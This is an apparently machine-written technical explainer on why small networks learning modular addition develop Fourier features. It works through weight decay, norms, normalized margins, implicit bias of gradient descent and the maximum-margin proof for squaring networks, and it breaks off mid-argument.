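# How weight decay, norm minimization and margin maximization shape Fourier features in neural networks

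## What are Fourier features, and what do weight decay, norm and margin mean?

Modular addition is addition on a circle. The numbers run from 0 to p−1, and a sum that goes past p−1 starts again from 0, the way five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. When small neural networks learn this task from examples, their weights (the numbers adjusted during training) tend to settle into cosine waves over the numbers 0 to p−1, which researchers call Fourier features. Often the network gets every training example right early on, and only much later starts to answer new sums correctly.

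One explanation for both facts is that training is biased toward small weights. In some experiments this bias is explicit, because the training rule shrinks every weight a little at each step. In others it would have to come from the optimizer. Either way, the explanation needs an exact definition of "small", because a theorem proved for one measure of size may not hold for another.

### The task and the delay

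The network receives two numbers a and b and must output (a + b) mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by p, which is usually prime. Each input is a one-hot vector, a list of p entries that are all 0 except for a 1 in the position of the number. In this encoding, 3 is no closer to 4 than to any other number. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, describe such inputs as symbols with no internal structure, and the problem would be just as hard if the names of the numbers were shuffled. Any circular order in the trained weights therefore reflects how the symbols combine in the training examples.

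The network outputs p numbers, called logits, one for each possible answer. Its prediction is the answer with the largest logit. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability. Assigning equal probability to 113 answers gives a loss of ln 113, about 4.73, while a confident, correct network has a loss close to 0.

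There are only p² possible pairs, so an experimenter can list them all, train a network on a random subset and test it on the rest. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses p = 113, a common choice, and a 30% training split, which gives about 3,830 training pairs and 8,939 test pairs.

Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with about 400,000 parameters on tables of several operations with some entries missing. Their best-known run was on division mod 97, with half the table for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to match training accuracy. They named this late generalization grokking. It typically occurred when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize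 at all. With more data, training and held-out accuracy rose together. On one of their tables, the product of permutations of five objects, removing another 1% of the data near that limit raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%.

On the same permutation table, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the other training variants Power and colleagues tried. When they plotted the output weights for modular addition in two dimensions, the numbers lay along a loop, which was clearer in networks trained with weight decay. They deliberately left weight decay out of the million-step run on division, to show how late generalization can start. So weight decay speeds up grokking but isn't strictly necessary for it, at least with their optimizer and a very long run.

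### Waves that add

One can write any list of p numbers v(0), …, v(p−1) as a sum of waves. The discrete Fourier transform measures how much of each wave the list contains:

v̂(j) = Σₙ v(n) · exp(−2πi·jn/p), with n running from 0 to p−1.

The size of v̂(j) is the strength of frequency j, the wave that completes j full cycles between 0 and p. In a real-valued list, frequencies j and p−j have equal strength, so at p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies besides the constant. A pure cosine, cos(2πkn/p + φ), where the phase φ shifts the wave sideways, has strength only at k and p−k. A one-hot vector has strength 1 at every frequency.

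What makes waves useful for addition is an identity that Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, put at the start of their analysis. For any k from 1 to p−1, the number (a + b) mod p is the value of c that maximizes

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns, which here means that p divides k(a + b − c). Since p is prime and does not divide k, it must divide a + b − c, and exactly one c from 0 to p − 1 satisfies that. The wrap-around needs no separate step because adding p to a + b adds k full turns to the angle, which leaves the cosine unchanged.

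Take p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4. The sum is 7, and 7 mod 5 is 2.

| c | a + b − c | Cosine, k = 1 | Cosine, k = 2 | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer already scores highest, with 1 against 0.309 for the next highest. The last column shows why a network might use more than one frequency. The wrong answers that score highest on one wave score lowest on the other. A second frequency helps more when p is larger. At p = 113, the wave with k = 14 gives 0.998 to an answer that is off by 8, almost the same as the correct answer's 1, but the wave with k = 35 gives that wrong answer −0.990.

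A network that receives a and b separately has to build the cosine of their sum. The first step is a lookup: multiplying a weight matrix by a one-hot vector picks out one column, so the matrix can simply store cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) for every a. Writing w for 2πk/p, the rest is school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

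cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The first two lines multiply a function of a by a function of b, which requires a nonlinear layer. The third line requires only the fixed output weights cos(wc) and sin(wc).

### The first network that researchers took apart

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a trained transformer does more or less this. The transformer had one layer, with 512 neurons in its nonlinear part, and learned addition mod 113 from 30% of the pairs, with strong weight decay. It generalized after around 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs). The table of input weights had appreciable strength at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of five, which the paper calls key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 433 of the 512 neurons,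 products of sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. A weighted sum of five cosines of the form above accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits.

A good fit could still miss what the network depends on, so Nanda and colleagues also tested the effect of removing components. Removing every component of the logits outside the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the removed part was noise. When they instead removed the ten directions in the neuron activations that the output layer uses (a sine and a cosine for each key frequency), the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing. Four more runs from different random starting weights produced the same mechanism, each with three or four key frequencies, which varied between runs.

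They then followed the mechanism through training with two measurements. Restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies in the logits, and so tracks how good the wave mechanism is by itself. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and looks at the training pairs, which shows how far the network can still manage by memory. In the main run they distinguished three phases:

- Memorization, up to epoch 1,400. Training loss falls and so does excluded loss. The eventual key frequencies play no part yet.
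- Circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400. Training and test loss stay flat, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall. The network's answers on the training pairs come to depend on the waves, while the sum of squared weights goes down.
- Cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000. The sum of squared weights drops sharply, the weights become sparser in frequency, and test loss suddenly falls.

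Test accuracy thus jumps after the mechanism for adding is largely in place, once the remaining memorization no longer masks it. Both measurements require knowing the final key frequencies, so they can only be computed in hindsight. The role of weight decay is also partly inferred from timing, because the weights shrink while the circuit forms. Nanda and colleagues tested that role more directly by switching weight decay off, and saw no grokking unless another form of regularization took its place. This result is in tension with the million-step run of 2022, but the two experiments do not flatly contradict each other, since they differ in depth and task and the earlier one ran for 25 times as many steps.

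Most later work started from this picture and has revised parts of it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes trained two-layer networks as taking a majority vote across frequencies. It also describes phase alignment in each neuron, meaning that the phase of the neuron's output wave equals the sum of the phases of its two input waves. In networks with ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports input weights that look like square waves, jumping between two values instead of varying smoothly. The strongest frequencies in these weights still obey phase alignment. Idealized networks built only from the phases of networks trained on heavily mislabeled data reached 95.8% accuracy, while the trained networks themselves reached 0.40%.

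### Weight decay, coupled and decoupled

Weight decay shrinks the weights at every step of training. One can either multiply each weight by a number slightly below one or add a penalty to the loss, equal to λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty's gradient with respect to a weight θ is λθ, so descending it moves θ toward zero. In plain gradient descent, the two methods are equivalent. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and λ = 0.1, both methods reduce a weight of 2 by 0.1 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.02 in one step.

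They come apart in Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that for optimizers of this kind no choice of penalty reproduces direct shrinking. (Even momentum, which averages gradients over past steps, is enough to break the equivalence, according to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025).) Coupled weight decay adds the penalty to the gradient before Adam rescales it. The decoupled version, AdamW, shrinks the weights separately. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), leaving out a tiny constant in the denominators:

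coupled: θ ← θ − η(m̂ + λθ)/√v̂

decoupled: θ ← θ − η·m̂/√v̂ − ηλθ

where m̂ is a running average of the gradient and √v̂ its typical size. Suppose two weights both equal 2, with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, and suppose √v̂ is 10 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Coupled decay takes 0.00002 off the first and 0.0004 off the second, a twentyfold difference. Decoupled decay takes 0.0002 off each.

Nanda and colleagues used AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. Under the decoupled formula, each step multiplies every weight by 0.999, so without gradient updates to maintain it, a weight would halve in about 700 steps. Weight decay therefore has a strong effect over a run of 40,000 steps.

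AdamW, however, does not simply minimize the loss plus a penalty on squared weights. Loshchilov and Hutter showed that if Adam's rescaling stayed fixed, decoupled decay would correspond to a penalty that counts weights with large past gradients more heavily. The rescaling changes at every step, so even this is only a guide. This matters because the main theorems about margins assume an explicit norm penalty or ordinary gradient descent, while many of the experiments use AdamW.

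### Norms

A norm measures the overall size of the weights as one number. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. We get the L2,3 norm by taking the L2 norm of all the weights going into and out of each neuron, cubing these norms, adding them up and taking the cube root. The largest-weight norm is the largest absolute value of any weight.

Suppose a network has two neurons with weights (1, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 4). The neurons have L2 norms 3 and 4, so the whole network has L2 norm √(9 + 16) = 5, L2,3 norm ∛(27 + 64) ≈ 4.50 and largest weight 4. If one neuron instead has weights (3, 0, 4) and the other has only zeros, the L2 norm is still 5 and the largest weight is still 4, but the L2,3 norm rises to 5. A limit on the L2,3 norm therefore favors networks that spread their weights over many neurons, unlike a limit on the L2 norm.

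### Margin and homogeneous networks

The margin on a single pair is the correct answer's logit minus the largest wrong one, and the network's margin is the smallest such margin over the data points considered. If the k = 1 column of the table above were a network's logits, the margin would be 1 − 0.309 = 0.691 for all 25 pairs, because the cosine depends only on a + b − c. For the summed column, it would be 2.5.

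A network's raw margin can grow without any change in its predictions. For example, multiplying the k = 1 logits by ten raises the margin to 6.91 and lowers the cross-entropy loss from 0.85 to about 0.002, but every prediction stays the same. Comparing how well two networks arrange their weights therefore requires holding the overall size of the weights fixed. The normalized margin does this by measuring the margin after the weights are rescaled to norm one.

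The calculation is particularly simple for homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous of order ν if multiplying all its weights by any positive c multiplies its outputs by c to the power ν. Morwani and colleagues work with neurons that square their input. Such a neuron adds (u(a) + v(b))²·w(c) to the logit for c, where u and v are its input weights and w its output weights. If u(a) = 1, v(b) = 2 and w(c) = 1, it adds 9. Doubling all three weights gives 6² × 2 = 72, which is 2³ times as much, so ν = 3. (Expanding the square gives a term 2u(a)v(b), the kind of product that the trigonometry requires.) Lyu and Li (2019) point out in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* that a ReLU network without bias terms, the constants that neurons add to their inputs, is also homogeneous, with ν equal to its number of layers.

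For a homogeneous network, the normalized margin is the margin divided by the norm to the power ν. A squaring network has ν = 3, so one with norm 2 and margin 16 has a normalized margin of 16/8 = 2. Another with norm 3 and margin 40.5 has a normalized margin of 40.5/27 = 1.5, so its weights are arranged less well despite its larger raw margin. The normalized margin also depends on the choice of norm. Morwani and colleagues mostly use the L2,3 norm, whereas *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) divides by the cube of the largest weight. The 2023 transformer that made Fourier features famous is not homogeneous, because it has bias terms and its attention layer does not scale as a power of the weights. Theorems about homogeneous networks therefore apply to simpler models than this transformer.

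### Why these weights and not others?

*Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways to add on a clock, which are counting up hour by hour, adding and then subtracting 12, remembering the answer, and turning the hand of an imagined dial. A network can also add in more than one way, and Morwani and colleagues show this by constructing one from squaring neurons, with two neurons for each pair (a, b). The first neuron adds 1 if the first input is a and 1 if the second is b, squares the total, and contributes a quarter of the result to the logit for a + b. The second squares the difference between the same two terms, and a quarter of its result is subtracted from that logit. The two neurons together contribute 4/4 − 0 = 1 if both inputs match, 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 if only one matches, and 0 if neither does, so the network gets the entire addition table right.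 Its weight vectors are one-hot up to sign and scale, so every frequency is equally strong in them and they don't resemble waves.

The construction needs 2p² neurons, or 25,538 at p = 113, while the transformer has 512. Narrower networks may need waves to fit the full table, but fitting only the training data does not require them. By epoch 1,400, the transformer had fitted its training pairs without using its later key frequencies.

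Fourier features can represent modular addition, but *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) stresses that this does not mean training has to discover them. Two of the proposed explanations for why training finds them depend on the size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues prove that in a wide enough network with quadratic activations, only single-frequency neurons achieve the largest normalized L2,3 margin. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that weight decay favors whichever circuit produces larger logits for the same norm. Both explanations require that a small pull toward zero, applied to every weight regardless of what it computes, can decide between solutions that fit the training data equally well.

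## How does a small penalty on the weights become a preference for large margins?

Suppose two networks get every training pair right, but one has twice the normalized margin of the other. Cross-entropy alone does not favor either, because scaling up the weights can bring either network's loss arbitrarily close to zero. A penalty on the norm grows as the weights are scaled up, and the network with the larger normalized margin needs less scaling to reach the same low loss.

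Squaring networks are homogeneous of order 3, so their margin, the gap between the correct logit and the largest wrong one, is the cube of the norm times the normalized margin γ. A margin of g therefore requires a norm of (g/γ)^(1/3). For a margin of 10, a network with γ = 1 needs a norm of ∛10 ≈ 2.15, and one with γ = 2 needs only ∛5 ≈ 1.71. Doubling γ cuts the norm by about 21% and the squared norm, which weight decay penalizes, by about 37%.

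### The theorem

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, turned this trade-off into a theorem. Their objective is

L_λ(θ) = average cross-entropy + λ‖θ‖^r,

where θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖ is any norm and r is any positive power. The network must be homogeneous, its outputs must vary continuously with its weights, and some choice of weights must get every example in the loss right. Write γ* for the largest normalized margin that the network can achieve on those examples, and γ_λ for the normalized margin of the global minimizer, the weights with the lowest L_λ of all. The theorem states that γ_λ tends to γ* as λ goes to zero. (Rosset and colleagues had proved the linear case in 2004.)

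The margin uses the same norm as the penalty, so an L2 penalty leads to the largest L2 margin and an L2,3 penalty leads to the largest L2,3 margin. The power r does not affect the limit.

Informally, once the network fits the data, the objective is roughly exp(−‖θ‖^ν·γ) + λ‖θ‖^r. The first term rewards a large normalized margin and the second a small norm. The proof makes this precise by comparing the minimizer with a rival, the maximum-margin network scaled to the same norm. Both pay the same penalty, so the minimizer's cross-entropy cannot be higher than the rival's. With n examples, l possible answers and R = ‖θ_λ‖^ν, where θ_λ is the minimizer, the rival's cross-entropy is at most about (l − 1)·exp(−Rγ*). The minimizer's is at least about exp(−Rγ_λ)/n, since its worst example contributes that much by itself. Taking logarithms gives, approximately,

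γ* − γ_λ ≤ ln(n(l − 1))/R.

As λ shrinks, R grows without limit, so the gap closes. If R stayed bounded, the cross-entropy would stay above some positive value, and a scaled-up maximum-margin network could bring the whole objective below it.

The proof does not guarantee that the gap closes quickly. For addition mod 113 with 3,830 training pairs, ln(3,830 × 112) is about 13, so the minimizer's raw margin could be up to 13 short of the rival's. The argument therefore guarantees 90% of γ* only when the rival's raw margin reaches 130, where its loss is below 10⁻⁵⁴. This is a worst case, and actual networks may get close to γ* far sooner.

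### Why λ has to vanish

At a fixed λ, the best network may not be the one with the largest margin. Take a network of order 3 with two training examples, and for simplicity let the loss be the average of exp(−margin), with a penalty of λ times the squared norm. At norm one, weight direction A gives the two examples margins of 1 and 1, and direction B gives them 0.9 and 3. A has the larger normalized margin. Choosing the best norm for each direction gives these values of the objective:

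| λ | Lowest objective with A | Lowest objective with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0352 | 0.0346 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000507 | 0.000518 |

With the stronger penalty, B has the lower loss because its second example adds almost nothing, which more than offsets the slightly smaller margin on its first. With the weaker penalty, the weights are larger, and the exponential magnifies the difference between 0.9 and 1 until the example with the smallest margin determines which loss is lower.

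The weights grow very slowly as the penalty weakens. In this example, cutting λ a hundredfold raises A's best norm only from 1.77 to 2.18. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) proves that for two-class problems with a squared L2 penalty, the norm grows in proportion to (ln(1/λ))^(1/ν). At order ν = 3, doubling the norm requires an eightfold increase in ln(1/λ), for example by cutting λ from 0.01 to 10⁻¹⁶.

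They also prove something about the weights themselves. As λ goes to zero, the direction of the minimizer approaches that of a solution to a different problem, which is to find the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least one. (Several solutions may tie, in which case the minimizers can alternate between them.)

### The smallest norm and the largest margin

Minimizing the norm subject to a margin of at least one is the same problem as maximizing the normalized margin. Lyu and Li give a short proof. If weights of norm one have a positive margin γ, multiplying them all by c changes the margin to c^ν·γ, which reaches one when c = γ^(−1/ν). That is the smallest norm at which this direction satisfies the constraint. This norm decreases as γ grows, so the direction with the largest normalized margin satisfies the constraint with the smallest norm.

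For example, a squaring network with a normalized margin of 2 can reach a margin of one at norm 2^(−1/3) ≈ 0.79, while one with a normalized margin of 1.5 needs a norm of about 0.87. The target of one is arbitrary, since a target of ten would multiply both norms by ∛10 and the first network would still need the smaller norm.

A preference for small weights is equivalent to a preference for large margins, as long as the network is homogeneous and both are defined with the same norm.

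### Gradient descent without a penalty

Some networks acquire large margins with no penalty in the loss at all. Researchers call an optimizer's tendency to pick some solutions over others that fit equally well its implicit bias. The basic result, by Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, concerns logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. On separable data, meaning that some weight vector classifies every example correctly, the loss has no minimum at any finite weights. Gradient descent keeps lowering it by growing the weights forever, and the question is in which direction they grow. Soudry and colleagues proved that

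w(t) = ŵ·ln t + ρ(t),

where w(t) is the weight vector after t steps, ŵ is the smallest vector that gives every example a margin of at least one, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set. Since ln t grows without limit, the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ, the L2 maximum-margin direction.

The preference for large margins comes from the exponential tail of the loss, which scales each example's contribution to the gradient by about exp(−margin). Once the margins are large, only the examples with the smallest margins still contribute noticeably, so the weights come to consist of contributions from those examples. The maximum-margin solution is also built from the examples with the smallest margins.

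The loss falls like 1/t, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction falls only like 1/ln t. Between step 10³ and step 10⁶, the loss falls about a thousandfold while the distance only halves, and it doesn't halve again until step 10¹². The margin can therefore keep improving long after the training error reaches zero. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that much of the slowness comes from vanishing gradients. With step sizes that grow to compensate, the rate for linear models with exponential loss improves to ln t/√t. They also found that losses with heavy enough tails do not lead to the L2 maximum-margin direction.

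Lyu and Li extended the result from linear models to homogeneous networks. They track a smoothed version of the normalized margin, which for the exponential loss is ln(1/L)/‖θ‖^ν, with L the sum of exp(−margin) over the examples. It differs from the normalized margin by at most ln n/‖θ‖^ν, which vanishes as the weights grow. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, the smoothed margin never decreases. This is because the weights move only by growing along their current direction and turning away from it. Growth alone does not change the normalized margin, and Lyu and Li prove that any turning raises the smoothed margin. Their theorem for ordinary gradient descent requires a smooth network, such as one with squaring neurons. Their version for gradient flow, where the steps are infinitely small, also covers ReLU.

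In Lyu and Li's theorem, the norm of the weights grows with training time t like (ln t)^(1/ν). The norm of the penalized minimizer follows the same law with 1/λ in place of t, so training longer without a penalty resembles weakening the penalty. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on images of handwritten digits at a constant learning rate, the normalized margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012, with a training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

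The margin also rose in their networks with bias terms, which are not homogeneous. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) proves a similar monotonic improvement for nearly homogeneous networks, provided the loss first gets small enough. The choice of optimizer also matters. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves that Adam and the newer Muon favor margins in other norms.

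### Stationary points and global optima

A margin can keep rising and still converge to a value below the maximum. Lyu and Li prove that the final direction satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the minimum-norm problem. At a KKT point, the weight vector is a sum of the margin gradients of the examples whose margin is exactly one, each multiplied by a non-negative coefficient. Every optimum of this problem is a KKT point. For linear models, every KKT point is also a global optimum, but for networks it may not be. Similarly, a point where a function's slope is zero may be its lowest point, a local dip or a saddle.

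A model with two weights, u and v, and one training example with margin u² + 2v² shows the difference. The point u = 1, v = 0 has margin one and norm one, and it satisfies the KKT conditions. But u = 0, v ≈ 0.71 reaches the same margin with a norm of only 0.71. The first point isn't even a local optimum, since v = 0.1 and u ≈ 0.99 also give margin one with a slightly smaller norm. If gradient descent starts with v = 0, v stays at 0 because its gradient is proportional to v. Under gradient flow from any nonzero starting value of v, v grows like the square of u and eventually becomes much larger than u.

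Gradient flow does not always escape suboptimal KKT points so easily. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) constructs a data set on which gradient flow in a two-layer ReLU network has a positive probability, over random starting weights, of heading toward a KKT point that is not even locally optimal. In one example, one neuron's weights never change while another's grow forever, so the first neuron's weights shrink to zero in the normalized network. The paper also shows that fully connected linear networks always reach a global optimum, and that in two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, a KKT point is at least a local optimum if every neuron receives a nonzero input on every example. Neither of these two results covers squaring neurons.

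Adding weight decay does not by itself remove the problem. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) studies homogeneous networks with large starting weights and a small L2 penalty. It proves that gradient flow first finds a kernel predictor, then switches sharply away from it and reaches KKT directions. It does not prove that these directions are globally optimal. Wei and colleagues prove convergence to the global minimum of the penalized loss, but for infinitely wide two-layer networks, trained with added noise, whose neurons are homogeneous of order 2. Squaring neurons are homogeneous of order 3, so this proof does not cover them.

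This gap matters for Fourier features because Morwani and colleagues use Wei and colleagues' theorem to justify studying maximum-margin networks in place of trained ones. That justification is rigorous for global minimizers as λ approaches zero, but it needs support from experiments for the networks that gradient descent finds.

### Weight decay in practice

Wei and colleagues also give a loose guarantee for positive λ and imperfect training. If λ is small enough relative to γ*, the number of examples and the number of classes, a network whose penalized loss is within a factor α ≤ 2 of the minimum has a normalized margin of at least γ*/(10·α^(ν/r)). For a squaring network with a squared-norm penalty and α = 2, this bound is about 1/28 of the maximum margin.

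Their simulations suggest that an ordinary penalty can enlarge the margin more visibly. They trained two-layer networks on 200 synthetic examples for 20,000 steps, once with λ = 0.0005 and once with λ = 0, from the same large starting weights. Over 20 trials, the penalized networks ended with larger normalized margins.

For modular addition, an experiment by Lyu, Jin and colleagues comes close to the theorem's conditions. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the pairs mod 97, using plain gradient descent and weight decay of 0.0001. The network is homogeneous even though its hidden layer has biases, because these scale together with the input weights. It generalized late, and more weight decay made it generalize sooner. Beyond a small threshold, however, weight decay interfered with fitting, and training accuracy eventually collapsed. Weight decay therefore has to be weak enough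 for the network to fit the data but strong enough to have an effect during the run, whereas the theorem describes only the limit as weight decay goes to zero.

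## Why is the maximum-margin network built from single-frequency neurons?

For networks of squaring neurons that see the whole addition table, Morwani and colleagues worked out exactly what the maximum-margin network looks like. Each neuron adds (u(a) + v(b))²·w(c) to the logit for c. If p is an odd prime and the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, its largest normalized L2,3 margin is

γ* = √(2/27) / (√p·(p − 1)).

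Every network that reaches this margin has the same form. The weights of each neuron are three cosine waves with one frequency k and one height λ:

u(a) = λ·cos(2πka/p + θ_u)

v(b) = λ·cos(2πkb/p + θ_v)

w(c) = λ·cos(2πkc/p + θ_w)

The phases satisfy θ_u + θ_v = θ_w, a condition called phase alignment. Neurons can differ in height, frequency and phases, but each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies must occur in at least one neuron.

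At p = 71, γ* is about 0.00046, so the smallest L2,3 norm that gives a margin of 10 is about 28.

The single-frequency weights come from a calculation about one neuron. The margin depends on the whole network and on the input pair it classifies worst, so the proof must first reduce the problem to a single neuron.

### From the worst pair to a single neuron

For any probability distribution q over the pairs (a, b), a network's smallest margin is at most its average margin under q. The largest average margin that any network can reach under q is therefore an upper bound on γ*.

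To prove that a network θ* has the largest margin, it is enough to find a distribution q* with two properties:

- No network has a larger average margin under q* than θ* does.
- q* gives weight only to pairs on which the margin of θ* is smallest.

The smallest margin of θ* then equals its average margin, which equals the ceiling. Morwani and colleagues call (θ*, q*) a certificate pair. All input pairs in the addition table play the same role, so they guess that q* is uniform. θ* must then have the same margin on all p² input pairs.

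The certificate also constrains every other optimal network. If a network's smallest margin is γ*, its average margin is at least γ*, and no network's average can be higher than that. The network therefore also maximizes the average margin, so it has every property that all maximizers of the average share.

The remaining obstacle is that each margin subtracts the largest wrong logit, and which wrong answer that belongs to depends on all the neurons at once. Morwani and colleagues therefore subtract a weighted average of the wrong logits instead, here with equal weights, and call the result the class-weighted margin. In the p = 5 table earlier, the wrong logits in the k = 1 column average −0.25, so the class-weighted margin is 1.25, while the ordinary margin is 0.691. In the summed column, all four wrong logits are −0.5, so both margins are 2.5.

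The class-weighted margin is never below the ordinary margin, so its largest average is an upper bound on γ*. A network can reach this bound only if all its wrong logits tie. But the class-weighted margin is linear in the logits, which are sums over neurons, so a network's average class-weighted margin is the sum of its neurons' separate contributions.

### The best single neuron

Expanding the square splits a neuron's output into u(a)²w(c), v(b)²w(c) and 2u(a)v(b)w(c). Adding a constant to every entry of w shifts all the logits equally, so it doesn't change the margins. The best w therefore has mean zero, because a constant component would only add norm. The two squared terms then average to zero over the inputs, since a + b takes each of the p possible answers once when a is fixed and b varies over all p values.

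Only the product u(a)·v(b)·w(a + b) is left, so a neuron's contribution to the average margin depends on how large this product is on average over the table.

The Fourier transform simplifies this average because a wave of a sum is a product of waves: exp(2πij(a + b)/p) = exp(2πija/p)·exp(2πijb/p). Over the full table, products of waves with different frequencies average zero. Each frequency in w therefore interacts only with the same frequency in u and v, and the neuron's expected class-weighted margin is

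2/((p − 1)p²) · Σ û(j)·v̂(j)·ŵ(−j), with j running over all nonzero frequencies.

No term mixes two frequencies, so combining several frequencies in one neuron's weights has no benefit, and it divides the neuron's norm among them.

To see how much norm there is to share, take a neuron with L2 norm one. Parseval's identity says that the squared strengths of a vector's frequencies add up to p times the sum of its squared entries, if the transform has no factor of 1/p in front. The total Fourier energy of u, v and w is therefore at most p. (The proof outline in the paper's main text has 1 in place of p, but the stated margin follows only with p, as in the appendix.)

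The phases are the easiest choice. The weights are real numbers, so frequencies j and p − j combine into a term proportional to

|û(j)|·|v̂(j)|·|ŵ(j)|·cos(θ_u + θ_v − θ_w).

Changing a phase does not change a neuron's norm, so the best neuron has θ_u + θ_v = θ_w, which makes the cosine 1. If its output phase were off by half a turn, the neuron would lower the average margin by as much as the best neuron raises it.

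For a fixed sum of squares, the product of the sizes of u, v and w is largest when the sizes are equal, so the three waves have the same amplitude.

What remains is how to divide the energy among frequencies, and this is where single-frequency neurons come from. Energy E at one frequency contributes in proportion to E^(3/2), since the contribution is a product of three strengths and each grows like √E. Spreading the energy evenly over K frequencies gives

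K·(E/K)^(3/2) = E^(3/2)/√K,

so it divides the contribution by √K. Two equal frequencies leave 71% of the best value, and 35 leave 17%. Even a neuron with 90% of its energy at one frequency and 10% at another reaches only 89%.

With all the energy at frequencies k and p − k, each of the three transforms has a squared strength of p/6 at both. The expected class-weighted margin is then

2/((p − 1)p²) · 2·(p/6)^(3/2) = √(2/27) / (√p·(p − 1)),

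which is γ*.

The memorizing network described earlier is the opposite extreme, because its one-hot weights are equally strong at every frequency. It gives every pair the same margin and all wrong answers the same logit. With its weights optimally balanced, its normalized L2,3 margin is 2/(3√3·p²), or about 0.000076 at p = 71, which is a sixth of γ*. Spreading the weights over 35 frequencies accounts for almost all of this reduction, a factor of √35 ≈ 5.9, and energy in the constant part of the weights accounts for the rest. The memorizing network needs 1.8 times the norm to reach the same margin as the wave network.

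### Putting the neurons together

Scaling a neuron from norm one to norm r multiplies its contribution by r³. The L2,3 norm constraint limits the sum of r³ over all neurons to one. A network's average class-weighted margin therefore cannot exceed γ*, and any collection of phase-aligned, single-frequency neurons with waves of equal height attains it whenever their values of r³ sum to one.

The proof depends on this freedom, because a network with just one of these neurons gets nearly the whole table wrong. The factor (u(a) + v(b))² is never negative, so the neuron gives its highest logit to the same answer for every pair, the one where w peaks. The network still reaches the maximum average class-weighted margin.

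Morwani and colleagues combine the neurons so that every pair comes out equally well. For each frequency, they want the network to output cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The trigonometric identities from earlier expand this into four products of three waves each, such as cos(2πka/p)·cos(2πkb/p)·cos(2πkc/p). Two neurons produce one such product. Writing x, y and z for its three factors,

(x + y)²·z − (x − y)²·z = 4xyz.

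The subtraction also removes x²z and y²z. These squared terms contribute nothing to the average, but on individual pairs they would push the logits toward wrong answers. Both neurons satisfy phase alignment, with phases (0, 0, 0) and (0, π, π) in this example.

Four products with two neurons each make eight neurons per frequency, or 4(p − 1) across all frequencies, which gives the width condition. At p = 113 this is 448 neurons, less than 2% of what the memorizing network needs.

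When every frequency has equal weight, the cosines sum to (p − 1)/2 for the correct answer and −1/2 for every wrong one. (Morwani and colleagues' appendix gives 0 for the wrong answers, but the argument only requires these values to be equal.) All wrong logits are therefore equal, and all pairs have the same margin. After rescaling to L2,3 norm one, that margin is exactly γ*, which completes the certificate.

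Every other optimal network must also maximize the average class-weighted margin, which is possible only if every neuron with nonzero weights is a best single neuron. A network with even one mixed-frequency neuron therefore has a margin below γ*.

### Why every frequency has to appear

So far, nothing prevents all the neurons from using the same frequency. At p = 71, a single cosine assigns 1 to the correct answer and an average of −1/70 to the wrong answers. The class-weighted margin is therefore 71/70, the same as for any mix of frequencies with the same budget.

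The ordinary margin is far smaller, because some wrong answer always lies one step from the correct one on that frequency's circle. That wrong answer scores cos(2π/71) ≈ 0.996 and the correct one scores 1, so the margin is 1 − cos(2π/71), or about 0.004.

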